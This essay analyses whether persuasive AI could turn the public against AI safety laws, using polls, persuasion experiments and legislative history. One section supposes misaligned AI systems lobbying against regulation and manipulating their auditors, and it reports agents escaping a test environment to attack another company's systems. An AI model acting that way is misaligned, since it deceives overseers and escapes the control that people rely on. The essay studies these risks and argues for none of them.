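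Users' reactions to a law would depend on how it affected the product. A ban on training larger models would not affect today's chatbots. An age limit on companion bots, or an order to withdraw a dangerous model, would take a product away from people who use it daily. Attached users might also want more regulation, such as a rule that companies must keep old models available. The GPT-4o protests support the claim that users would defend a product, but not the broader claim that they would oppose AI laws.

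### Foreign states

Governments already use AI and fake accounts to influence politics in other countries. Recorded Future (2024) described CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that used more than 1,000 invented journalists to publish altered news articles about the American presidential election, often within 24 hours of the originals. According to Fortune (2024), Spamouflage, a network linked to China, created accounts that posed as Americans. The article lists gun control, crime, race relations and the war in Gaza as subjects they posted about, but not AI law.

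A foreign government might want American AI laws to be either stricter or weaker. A country that is behind in AI might want stricter laws, because they would slow its main competitor. It would have more reason to attack those laws if they were part of an agreement that also bound its own developers, since the agreement might collapse without American support. It might also oppose limits on the sale of advanced chips, because those limits affect it directly. Foreign interference is therefore a bigger danger to an international ban on superintelligence than to a state law on incident reports.

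Such a campaign could also backfire if it were exposed. If voters learned that a foreign government was attacking an AI law, politicians who agreed with the attack would have to explain why.

### AI systems with aims of their own

An AI system might argue against AI laws because they threaten its goals. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that AI systems with misaligned objectives (aims their makers did not intend) could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgments of their auditors. They did not test this.

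To argue against a law on its own initiative, an AI would need a lasting aim that the law interfered with, such as avoiding changes to itself. It would also have to recognize the law as an obstacle and argue against it consistently across many separate conversations without its developer noticing or stopping it.

The evidence covers only parts of this question. In the self-preference experiments, the model's preference changed when researchers changed the name it was given. When told that it was Kingo, a fictional model, the AI strongly preferred Kingo's fictional maker. This looks more like a habit of approving of whatever is associated with its given name than a lasting aim to protect its own interests.

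AI systems have also acted against their developers' wishes. Infobae reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but the agents attacked computers and did not try to change anyone's mind about a law. There is no publicly known case of an AI campaigning against regulation for its own purposes. For now this is a possibility to watch for, and the concern that persuasive AI could undermine AI laws does not depend on it.

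### Can supporters of regulation use the same tools?

Supporters of AI laws can use persuasive AI too. They can buy access to the same chatbots, and the Public First network reported spending more in 2026 than Leading the Future did. They also know how to present themselves favorably. Transformer noted that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

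If both sides used equally good AI to talk with the same people equally often, their effects might roughly cancel, which would help existing laws survive but make new ones harder to pass. When a law is popular, however, its opponents have more people to win over, so the same effort does not produce the same results for both sides.

Suppose 70 of every 100 voters support an audit law. Each side's AI talks with a random half of them, which means 35 supporters and 15 opponents of the law. If both AIs convert 48 percent of the people who disagree with them, as AI did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the result is:

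| | People who disagree with it | People it converts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI arguing against the law | 35 | 35 × 0.48 = 16.8 |
| AI arguing for the law | 15 | 15 × 0.48 = 7.2 |

Support falls from 70 to 70 − 16.8 + 7.2 = 60.4 percent, although neither side had a better AI or a bigger budget. The real drop would be much smaller, because the 48 percent comes from volunteers questioned right after a chat, and some of them would have changed their answer anyway. But support would still fall toward half at any conversion rate the two sides share, and an unpopular law would gain support in the same way.

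Access may not stay equal either. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI, so that a campaign could beat opponents who have a stronger case. Developers use their new models before anyone else and decide which customers get them and for what purposes. If a company forbids political campaigning with its products, groups on both sides that follow the rule can't campaign with them, but the company still can. Openly available models reduce this advantage if they are nearly as persuasive as the best private ones.

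Finally, one side may be more willing to deceive. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the experiments, so an honest campaign could lose some ground to a dishonest one that can always invent more claims. The honest campaign could recover some of that ground if somebody exposed its opponents, but the Acutus site operated for almost four months before an email to the wrong person gave it away.

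## Could it turn public opinion against AI laws?

A campaign against AI laws in the United States would start with most of the public opposed to it. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans and independents.

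Polls from the fall of 2026 had similar results. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. After President Trump and about twenty technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

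These majorities favor safety in general, but laws impose specific requirements, and Gallup didn't ask which ones people wanted to keep. While 97 percent agreed that AI should be subject to rules, only 54 percent wanted the government to write them. Another option, having companies agree on a shared set, drew 53 percent, so some people evidently chose both. An opponent of an AI law therefore doesn't have to argue against safety. They can argue that industry standards would work better, and about half the public already wants such standards.

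Support for the strictest laws depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe. When Quinnipiac offered slower development as an alternative to a pause, only 30 percent chose a pause, while 47 percent chose slower development, 14 percent the current pace and 5 percent faster development. The polls were about a year apart and used different wording, but the milder option probably explains much of the gap. A persuader may therefore not face an 80 percent majority in favor of banning superintelligence.

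### How much do voters care?

Few Americans treat AI as their main political concern. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in November 2026, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. In October, the Pew Research Center asked people to name issues in their own words. Ethics in government came second to the economy, with 9 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *من حرب إيران إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This means that at most 9 percent named AI.

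In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent of senior congressional staff named AI or data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. They answered in April, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the figure for AI might be higher now.

AI looks more important when pollsters ask about it directly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. But the question was about data centers, not AI laws, and big majorities opposed having one in their own community. Earlier in the year, CBS had traced this opposition to worries about the environment and resources. Someone who votes against a data center because of the local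 water supply may never have heard of safety frameworks or incident reports. Still, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose data centers.

Politicians can easily ignore broad support of this kind. A legislator who votes against an AI law that 80 percent of constituents favor risks little if nearly all of them vote based on the cost of living. Reversing that support is much harder than ignoring it. To cut it from 80 to 50 percent nationally, a campaign would have to change the minds of around 80 million American adults.

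People's support is also easier to shift when they have given the issue little thought, as with the ballot measure on psychedelics. Party loyalty doesn't keep the majority from changing its mind either. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI, although about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

### What happens when people discuss AI policy with a chatbot?

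Chatbots can change people's views on AI policy even when nobody has told them to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed a few related policy proposals from a set of 65 and rated those proposals before and after. About a quarter were a control group and talked about travel instead.

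Thirty-four of the 65 proposals were about chatbots. For instance, people rated whether chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", and whether they should use someone's past conversations without telling that person. The others covered American political issues such as taxes, climate and voting.

About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the share was nearly the same for the chatbot proposals as for the political issues. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual answers moved an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 points on the political issues. The larger movement on the chatbot proposals may mean that people have less settled opinions about AI, or that they answered those questions less carefully.

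These averages count movement in either direction. If half the participants had moved up by 1.3 points and the other half down by 1.3, the average would still be 1.3, but overall support would not have changed. The 1.30 is therefore not comparable to the 13-point persuasive effect in the experiments with debaters, where movements in opposite directions cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments that instruct a model to persuade.

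To judge whether this influence was good for people, they also compared it with the results of earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, pollsters measure the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, question competing experts and discuss proposals in small groups. Proposals that had gained support in these polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI, but not after conversations about travel. The six models had very similar effects on people's views. An ordinary assistant seems to move people in roughly the direction that informed discussion would, which is a mild reason to doubt that today's chatbots are quietly turning their users against regulation.

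Opinions grew closer together in the deliberative polls but spread slightly further apart after the chats, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the wider spread. If so, an assistant that nobody had designed to favor one side would mostly confirm its users' existing views, and most Americans already support AI safety rules.

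The experiment provides very little evidence about laws against catastrophic risk. Its chatbot topics included how humanlike a chatbot should be and which sources it should cite, but not safety audits, limits on training or a ban on superintelligence. The models had no side to argue for. The deliberative poll on chatbots dates from 2023 and included only 393 Americans, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can go out of date quickly on a subject like AI.

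### The argument about China

An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, came closer to testing an argument against AI regulation. Pollsters asked people to choose between policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible and policies that would put limits on it. They then asked again after having people consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits.

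Some of this change may be temporary, or may come from respondents politely giving the answer the poll obviously hinted at. But the poll shows that a familiar argument can noticeably weaken support for limits on AI even when no chatbot makes it.

The argument relies on a belief most people already hold. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent still thought it important to compete with China on AI. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent also wanted to keep safety rules, so at least 59 percent held both views (79 + 80 − 100). A persuader could argue that one particular law would give China the lead without challenging either view.

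Public opinion about AI laws can be very stable. University of Maryland researchers tracked support for two AI policies, one of them a ban on deepfakes in political campaigns. In 2024, 84 percent of people favored one and 83 percent favored the other, and support has since moved by no more than a few percentage points. People heard arguments about AI from all sides in that time, whereas the poll about China tested the effect of a single unanswered argument.

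### From a paid conversation to an election

AI's persuasive effects in experiments are large partly because researchers measure them within minutes. The later follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 2,782 people from the policy conversations after a median of ten months. By then, most of the effect had disappeared.

| Persuader | Effect right after (points) | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Share that remained |
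| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't. But people who had talked with AI were about as likely to answer as people who had talked with a human, so the comparison between the two groups is probably fair.

AI's persuasive effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o lost 60 percent of its effect in the first month. At that rate, about 0.01 percent (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months, but the other study found that 14 percent did. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

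If the date of the decision is known, as with an election or a referendum, an opponent of a law can plan for this by having the conversations in the last few days beforehand. Keeping an established law unpopular for years would take continual contact with the same people.

#### Who would be listening?

An AI can most easily reach people who already use a chatbot. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 93 percent had used one. That figure is probably too high for the whole population, because the survey was conducted online among people with good digital skills. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, 58 percent had used a chatbot and 35 percent used one at least weekly.

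Most of this use is unrelated to politics. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, one quarter had meaningful conversations with it at least occasionally, for example about religion, politics or music. Combining the two surveys suggests that roughly 9 percent of adults (0.35 × 0.25) have such conversations. Only some of them discuss politics with a chatbot, and very few are likely to bring up AI law. A company could have its chatbot raise the subject uninvited, but users would notice.

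When people do ask, many believe the answer. Between 63 and 70 percent of Enock and Margetts' respondents at least somewhat trusted chatbots' accuracy on elections and four other public subjects. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts, online search, and friends and family on most topics. People who trust AI may also be less likely to support AI laws. In the Gallup survey, 30 percent of those who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56 percent of those who preferred speed. An assistant that earned people's trust with good everyday advice might weaken their support for regulation without mentioning it, but a correlation in one survey can't establish that.

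#### What campaigns achieve

Evidence from ordinary campaigns gives a sense of how much political messages change people's views in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomized experiments on political advertisements by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, who found small effects regardless of the message, its sender or its audience.

Conversation has worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite field experiments, which test campaigning on people in their everyday lives. In these experiments, professional canvassers had long conversations with people that durably changed their political attitudes. Text messages can also measurably affect voters.

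Campaigns have relied on advertising anyway because long conversations are expensive. AI can hold thousands of them at once for very little money, but each voter still has to give up 14 minutes, and most people who receive an unexpected text about AI audits will not.

The few who do reply would differ from the paid volunteers in the experiments. People who discuss AI law with a stranger without being paid may already be interested in it and have firm opinions about it, which would make them harder to persuade than the experiments suggest. They might also be more likely to vote.

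Participants in the persuasion experiments also heard only one side. In a real dispute over a law, voters who hear the case against it may also hear the case for it, or read about an AI accident. Distrust of the messenger can also make a message less persuasive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, so a company would probably persuade more people with a campaign that didn't carry its name.

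### How many supporters would have to change sides?

Suppose 80 percent of voters support an AI law. To bring support down to 50 percent, its opponents must convert 30 of every 80 supporters, which is 37.5 percent of them. Their success depends on how many supporters their AI talks with, how many of those it converts, and how many are still converted when the decision comes:

new support = 80% × (1 − r × c × k)

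Here r is the share of supporters the AI talks with, c is the share of those it converts, and k is the share of converts who have not changed back. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The values of r are invented.
- A strong persuader converts 48 percent, as AI did with initial opponents in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. As noted earlier, this is too high for real politics.
- A weak persuader converts 10 percent, which is also an invented figure.
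- All converts are still converted the next day, and 14 percent of them are after ten months. The 14 percent is the share of AI's average effect that remained in the follow-up, and converts might change back faster or slower.
- Nobody argues for the law, and nobody who opposed it at the start changes sides.

| Supporters the AI talks with | Share it converts | When people vote | Support for the law |
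| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 48% | Next day | 79.2% |
| 20% | 10% | Next day | 78.4% |
| 20% | 48% | Next day | 72.3% |
| 20% | 48% | Ten months later | 78.9% |
| All | 10% | Next day | 72.0% |
| All | 48% | Ten months later | 74.6% |
| All | 48% | Next day | 41.6% |

The law loses its majority only in the last row. Even with the strong persuader and a vote the next day, the AI would have to talk with 78 percent of the law's supporters (0.375 / 0.48) to end that majority, which is more than 60 percent of all voters. No campaign holds long conversations with that many people in its final days.

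#### Repeated conversations

Talking with the same people again and again could do more than a single conversation. Suppose the AI talks with a group of supporters at regular intervals. Just after each conversation, a share x of the group opposes the law. By the next conversation, a share m of those converts still oppose it, and the AI then converts a share c of everyone else. Once this settles into a steady pattern,

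x = m × x + c × (1 − m × x), which gives x = c / (1 − m × (1 − c))

For monthly conversations, m can be 0.4, the share of the effect that remained after a month in the 2025 study. The matching value for weekly conversations is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.8. The table gives the share of the group that opposes the law just after a conversation.

| How often the AI talks with them | Weak persuader (10%) | Strong persuader (48%) |
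| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 10% | 48% |
| Every month | 16% | 61% |
| Every week | 35% | 82% |

Weekly contact makes the weak persuader about three and a half times as effective. If it talked with every supporter each week, it would come close to the 37.5 percent it needs. This is another reason to worry about slightly biased assistants, which people use all the time.

Like the earlier estimate for long relationships, however, the model assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely. Reaching enough people is also still the main obstacle. If the weak persuader discussed the law weekly with only 9 percent of the people who support it, overall support would fall from 80 to about 77.5 percent.

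#### A smaller majority

The persuader could reach a much smaller share of supporters and still succeed if the law starts with less support. Suppose opponents turn the dispute into a choice between government rules and industry standards, and 54 percent of people favor the government's version, as in the Gallup survey. Support falls to 50 percent if 4 of every 54 supporters, or 7.4 percent, switch. With a vote the next day, the strong persuader would have to talk with about 15 percent of supporters, compared with 78 percent in the original example. That is still a very large campaign, but a close election in a single state might justify the expense.

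At its current strength and reach, persuasive AI therefore looks unlikely to turn an 80 percent majority against AI safety rules in general. It is more likely to turn the public against a specific law with narrow majority support.

### Making the law matter less

Opponents may not need to change anyone's opinion of a law if they can get its supporters to stop caring about it. A legislator might have 1,000 voters, 800 of whom support an AI law. If 40 of those supporters care enough to vote against the legislator for opposing the law, and 20 of the other 200 voters would do so for supporting it, the legislator has a reason to support the law because opposing it would lose more votes.

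If 20 of the 40 committed supporters decide that the cost of living matters more to them, this reason disappears. Those 20 people are 2.5 percent of the law's supporters. To bring support down to 50 percent, opponents would have to convert 300 people, 15 times as many. A later poll would still show 80 percent support, and the legislator's decision would seem to go against public opinion.

The 40 and the 20 are made up, and the ratio depends on them. But whenever only a small minority of a law's supporters would base their vote on it, a campaign to distract that minority needs to influence far fewer people than a campaign to turn the majority against the law.

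The importance voters give an issue can also drop quickly by itself. Gallup (2022) found that 55 percent of American voters rated gun policy as extremely important to their vote in June 2022, shortly after a mass shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Four months later the figure had fallen by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, and some voters may have thought the law had dealt with the problem. Over a longer period, the share of Americans whose top concern was terrorism fell from 46 percent in the month after the September 11 attacks to less than 1 percent in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

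An opponent of an AI law might therefore wait for interest to fade and then use persuasive AI to keep it from returning. After an accident, a chatbot could reassure worried users. An assistant could also omit AI law when someone asks how two candidates differ, and few users would notice the omission.

It could be difficult to find and distract the right people. Those who would base their vote on AI law are likely to know the most about it and be the least willing to drop it. A campaign can also draw attention to the law it opposes, as happened when Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores mobilized AI safety advocates. Researchers have mostly measured whether AI changes which side people take, so there is much less evidence about whether it can change how much they care about an issue.

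Data centers may help keep AI on voters' minds. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72 percent of people in one poll opposed having an AI data center in their community. People who live near a data center see it every day, even when AI is not in the news. Their concern would help an AI law only if they connected the data center with the AI models it runs.

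## How could a loss of support undo a law?

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) asks why some American reforms last and others unravel after becoming law, a period that most studies of lawmaking leave out. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) explains that the book covers reforms that serve the general public but that powerful interest groups do not support and often oppose. AI safety laws fit this description fairly well, although a few developers support them.

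Laws are most at risk while they are young, and even the oldest of the four laws described earlier, the EU's AI Act, has been in force for little more than two years. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik cited research finding that a federal program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, and a 1 percent chance of ending outright. If the risk is the same every year, 60 to 66 percent of programs get through the decade unchanged (0.95¹⁰ to 0.96¹⁰), and about 90 percent survive in some form (0.99¹⁰). These were spending programs, whose recipients have a reason to defend them, so a law that only imposes duties may be more vulnerable.

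### Who defends a law after it passes?

A law can create groups that later protect it, which political scientists call positive policy feedback. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer cite Social Security, which gave older Americans money and more confidence that they could influence politics, and so helped make them the most politically active age group. Even this law started weakly, because workers began paying the tax in 1937 but retirement benefits were not due until 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the date forward to 1940 and made the payments more generous.

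An AI safety law doesn't give people a benefit as visible as a monthly payment. If a safety framework stops an AI system from helping with an attack, the people who would have died never find out, so they don't organize to defend the law. Patashnik made a similar point about public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Their total benefit may be very large, but it is much harder to build a coalition around them than around a benefit people can see.

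Some laws with thinly spread benefits have lasted anyway, including the Clean Air Act and the deregulation of American airlines. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, such laws usually last because they change institutions or give some group of service providers an income to protect. Illinois' SB 315 might create such a group, because the firms that carry out its yearly audits would lose business if the legislature repealed it. But these firms may defend the law half-heartedly, since an auditor paid by a developer could prefer an easy audit to a strict one. Keith reports that Utah legislators are already considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest.

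Companies that have spent money to comply with a law might also defend it. A developer that has already hired safety staff and built a reporting system gains little from repeal, and might want its competitors to bear the same costs. But most of the duties in the American laws are cheap for a company with billions in revenue, so the investment may be too small to change any company's position.

A law also lasts longer if it weakens the institutions its opponents rely on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it abolished the board that had protected them from competition. The tax reform of 1986 left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists gradually won back their loopholes. AI laws so far resemble the tax reform. They add duties for developers without reducing developers' ability to lobby, and developers' revenue, which could fund more lobbying, is growing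 quickly.

### Few companies pay, and everyone benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who pays for them and who gains. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes how he sent students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s, partly to test the theory that industries end up controlling their regulators, and then developed this classification more fully. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives an outline of it:

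| | A few people or firms benefit | Many people benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications rules) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics |

AI safety laws, like laws that close tax loopholes, impose costs on a few and spread the benefits widely. The costs fall on a handful of developers, while the benefit to each member of the public is very small or very uncertain. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because it usually takes a determined politician or campaigner to act for a public that isn't organized. Alex Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Doug Fiefia in Utah have all done this for AI safety laws.

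Suppose an audit law costs five developers $20 million a year each and is worth $500 million a year to 250 million people. The law's benefits are five times its costs, but each developer could spend up to $20 million a year to get rid of it and still come out ahead. The law is worth only $2 a year to each citizen, which is too little to justify spending an evening writing to a legislator. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes how the economist Mancur Olson's work on organizations leads to the same prediction about clean air, that lawmakers will hear too little from the people who benefit from it.

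The Clean Air Act survived, so this prediction can fail. But dirty air is easier to notice than a risky AI model, so the prediction may be more accurate for AI laws. Patashnik and Zelizer add that the imbalance gets worse after a law passes, because the public's enthusiasm fades just as the losing side prepares for the next fight. Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver have a checklist for spotting such problems while a law is still being designed, which is summarized in an interview with Patashnik (Brown University, 2020). One of the warning signs he gave there is large short-term losses for a few groups and diffuse benefits for everybody else.

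He also thought that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last. Interest groups matter more in the long run, because they know how a law affects them even if the details are buried in regulations. So although 80 percent of Americans favor AI safety rules, their support may protect any particular law less than one might expect.

### When people think the problem is solved

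Passing a law can itself reduce the demand for regulation. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared public opinion to a device that calls for heat only until the room is warm enough. His model is

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it asks for. Wlezien tested the model on defense and five kinds of social spending. Pollsters had asked Americans almost every year since 1973 whether the country spent too little, too much or the right amount on each. When Congress increased the money for something, fewer people afterwards asked for more.

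If the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 to 10, and the public wants 6 but has 2, the gap, R, is 4. A new law that raises the rules to 5 reduces R to 1. Polls would then show much less support for the government doing more about AI, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. Volunteers might leave and donors might turn to other causes, so the law would have fewer active defenders. But the same mechanism also gives the law some protection, because repealing it would return R to 4 and revive the demand for rules.

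A persuader could try to lower P* by convincing people that strict rules are harmful, which is what the persuasion experiments mostly measured. Or it could convince them that P is already high, without changing their values. A chatbot that described the AI industry as "already heavily regulated" would only have to mislead people about the facts, and few voters know enough about SB 53 to object. This approach has limits, though. When technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures in 2026, most Americans still wanted mandatory standards.

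The public may not respond to AI regulation as it does to defense spending. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report clear effects of policy on news coverage, and of coverage on opinion, in defense, welfare and health, but not in education or the environment. News outlets reported changes in environmental spending particularly badly. AI rules may be more like the environment, because they are technical and have no yearly budget figure that sums them up. If the public hardly notices a new AI law, its demand for regulation won't fall much when the law passes, but it also won't protest much when legislators weaken the law.

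### Six ways to lose a law

Opponents can block a law or gradually weaken it at several points. They can usually do so if the law's supporters stop speaking up for it, even if public opinion hasn't turned against it.

#### The bill fails

Most bills fail whether or not anybody campaigns against them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or under 12 percent, became law. Because a bill has to pass every stage and opponents need to block it at only one, a lack of active support is enough to defeat it.

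Organized opposition doesn't always succeed. Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill, SB 5, in 2026, and the governor signed it even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. A bill can also come back. Fiefia now says he withdrew his Utah bill, which the White House called "unfixable", and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

#### Legislators weaken it

A law can lose its most demanding parts without being repealed. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, has survived more than a decade of attacks, but Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance, the tax on expensive health plans, and the board meant to restrain costs. Patashnik recalled that economists had considered some of these provisions the most important for controlling spending. The rule protecting people with existing illnesses, which had been popular from the start, survived.

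In an AI law, the equivalents of the lost provisions might be the audits, penalties and short deadlines for reporting incidents. A voter who supports "AI safety" may have no view on any of them. New York's governor insisted on changes to the RAISE Act before she signed it, and she could do this without New Yorkers thinking worse of AI regulation. Opponents who want to weaken a law need the public not to object to changes in its details, which can happen even while general support for the law stays high.

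#### The start date moves

The EU AI Act's most extensive duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay, mainly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

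The delay became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

The standards were late and companies had lobbied for more time, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed to the delay. Concern that European companies were falling behind American and Chinese ones also contributed. There is no evidence that AI persuasion did. The delay also didn't require Europeans to turn against the Act. A delay leaves every duty in the law, and the Act's supporters find it difficult to organize a protest against a later deadline.

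The same amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Legislators acted against these abuses, whose victims people can picture, while postponing duties whose benefits are harder to see.

Delaying a legal duty can lead to further losses. Until the duty takes effect, no auditor earns money from it, few companies invest in meeting it, and nobody can point to a case where it worked. The delay also gives opponents another chance to argue for changes.

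#### Congress overrides the states

Preemption would let opponents undo several state laws at once. The technology industry argues that companies need one set of rules for the whole country. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of the total is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption.

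Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override a state law. Broadband Breakfast points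 out that none of these measures is a statute.

Meanwhile, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, looked for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. It would have frozen state laws for three years, but only those about the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the act would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers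 in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill changed again after the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On November 19 Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. At a panel in early December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director expected a comprehensive law within a year.

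Preemption needs votes in Congress, so its backers can't rely on inaction as opponents of a new bill can. But they don't need voters to turn against AI rules, because a weak national law can look like regulation. Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling could decide if Illinois keeps its audits, and few voters would know the difference. Even with a floor, somebody would have to judge which state laws are "more protective". The 99–1 vote suggests that an obvious attempt to block every state law fails badly when people are paying attention. A technical clause in a long bill would have a better chance, especially if supporters of AI rules had gone quiet.

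#### A later majority repeals it

Of the ways to undo a law, repeal is the most likely to require a shift in public opinion. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would have to pay the full $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer people who would have gained the most, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later.

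Patashnik and Zelizer present this as an example of how false information can destroy a law, and it is the closest thing to a precedent for what persuasive AI might do. But older people also had a real grievance. The IBM Center for The Business of Government emphasizes that they objected to paying immediately for benefits they would receive later. False claims may have succeeded because they exaggerated an existing cost. Most AI laws don't charge voters directly, so a similar campaign would need to give people something else to fear, such as losing a chatbot they use every day.

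Legislators can repeal a law even when the public hasn't turned against it. Colorado replaced its AI Act while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". There is no sign that Coloradans had turned against AI regulation or that anyone had used persuasive AI on them.

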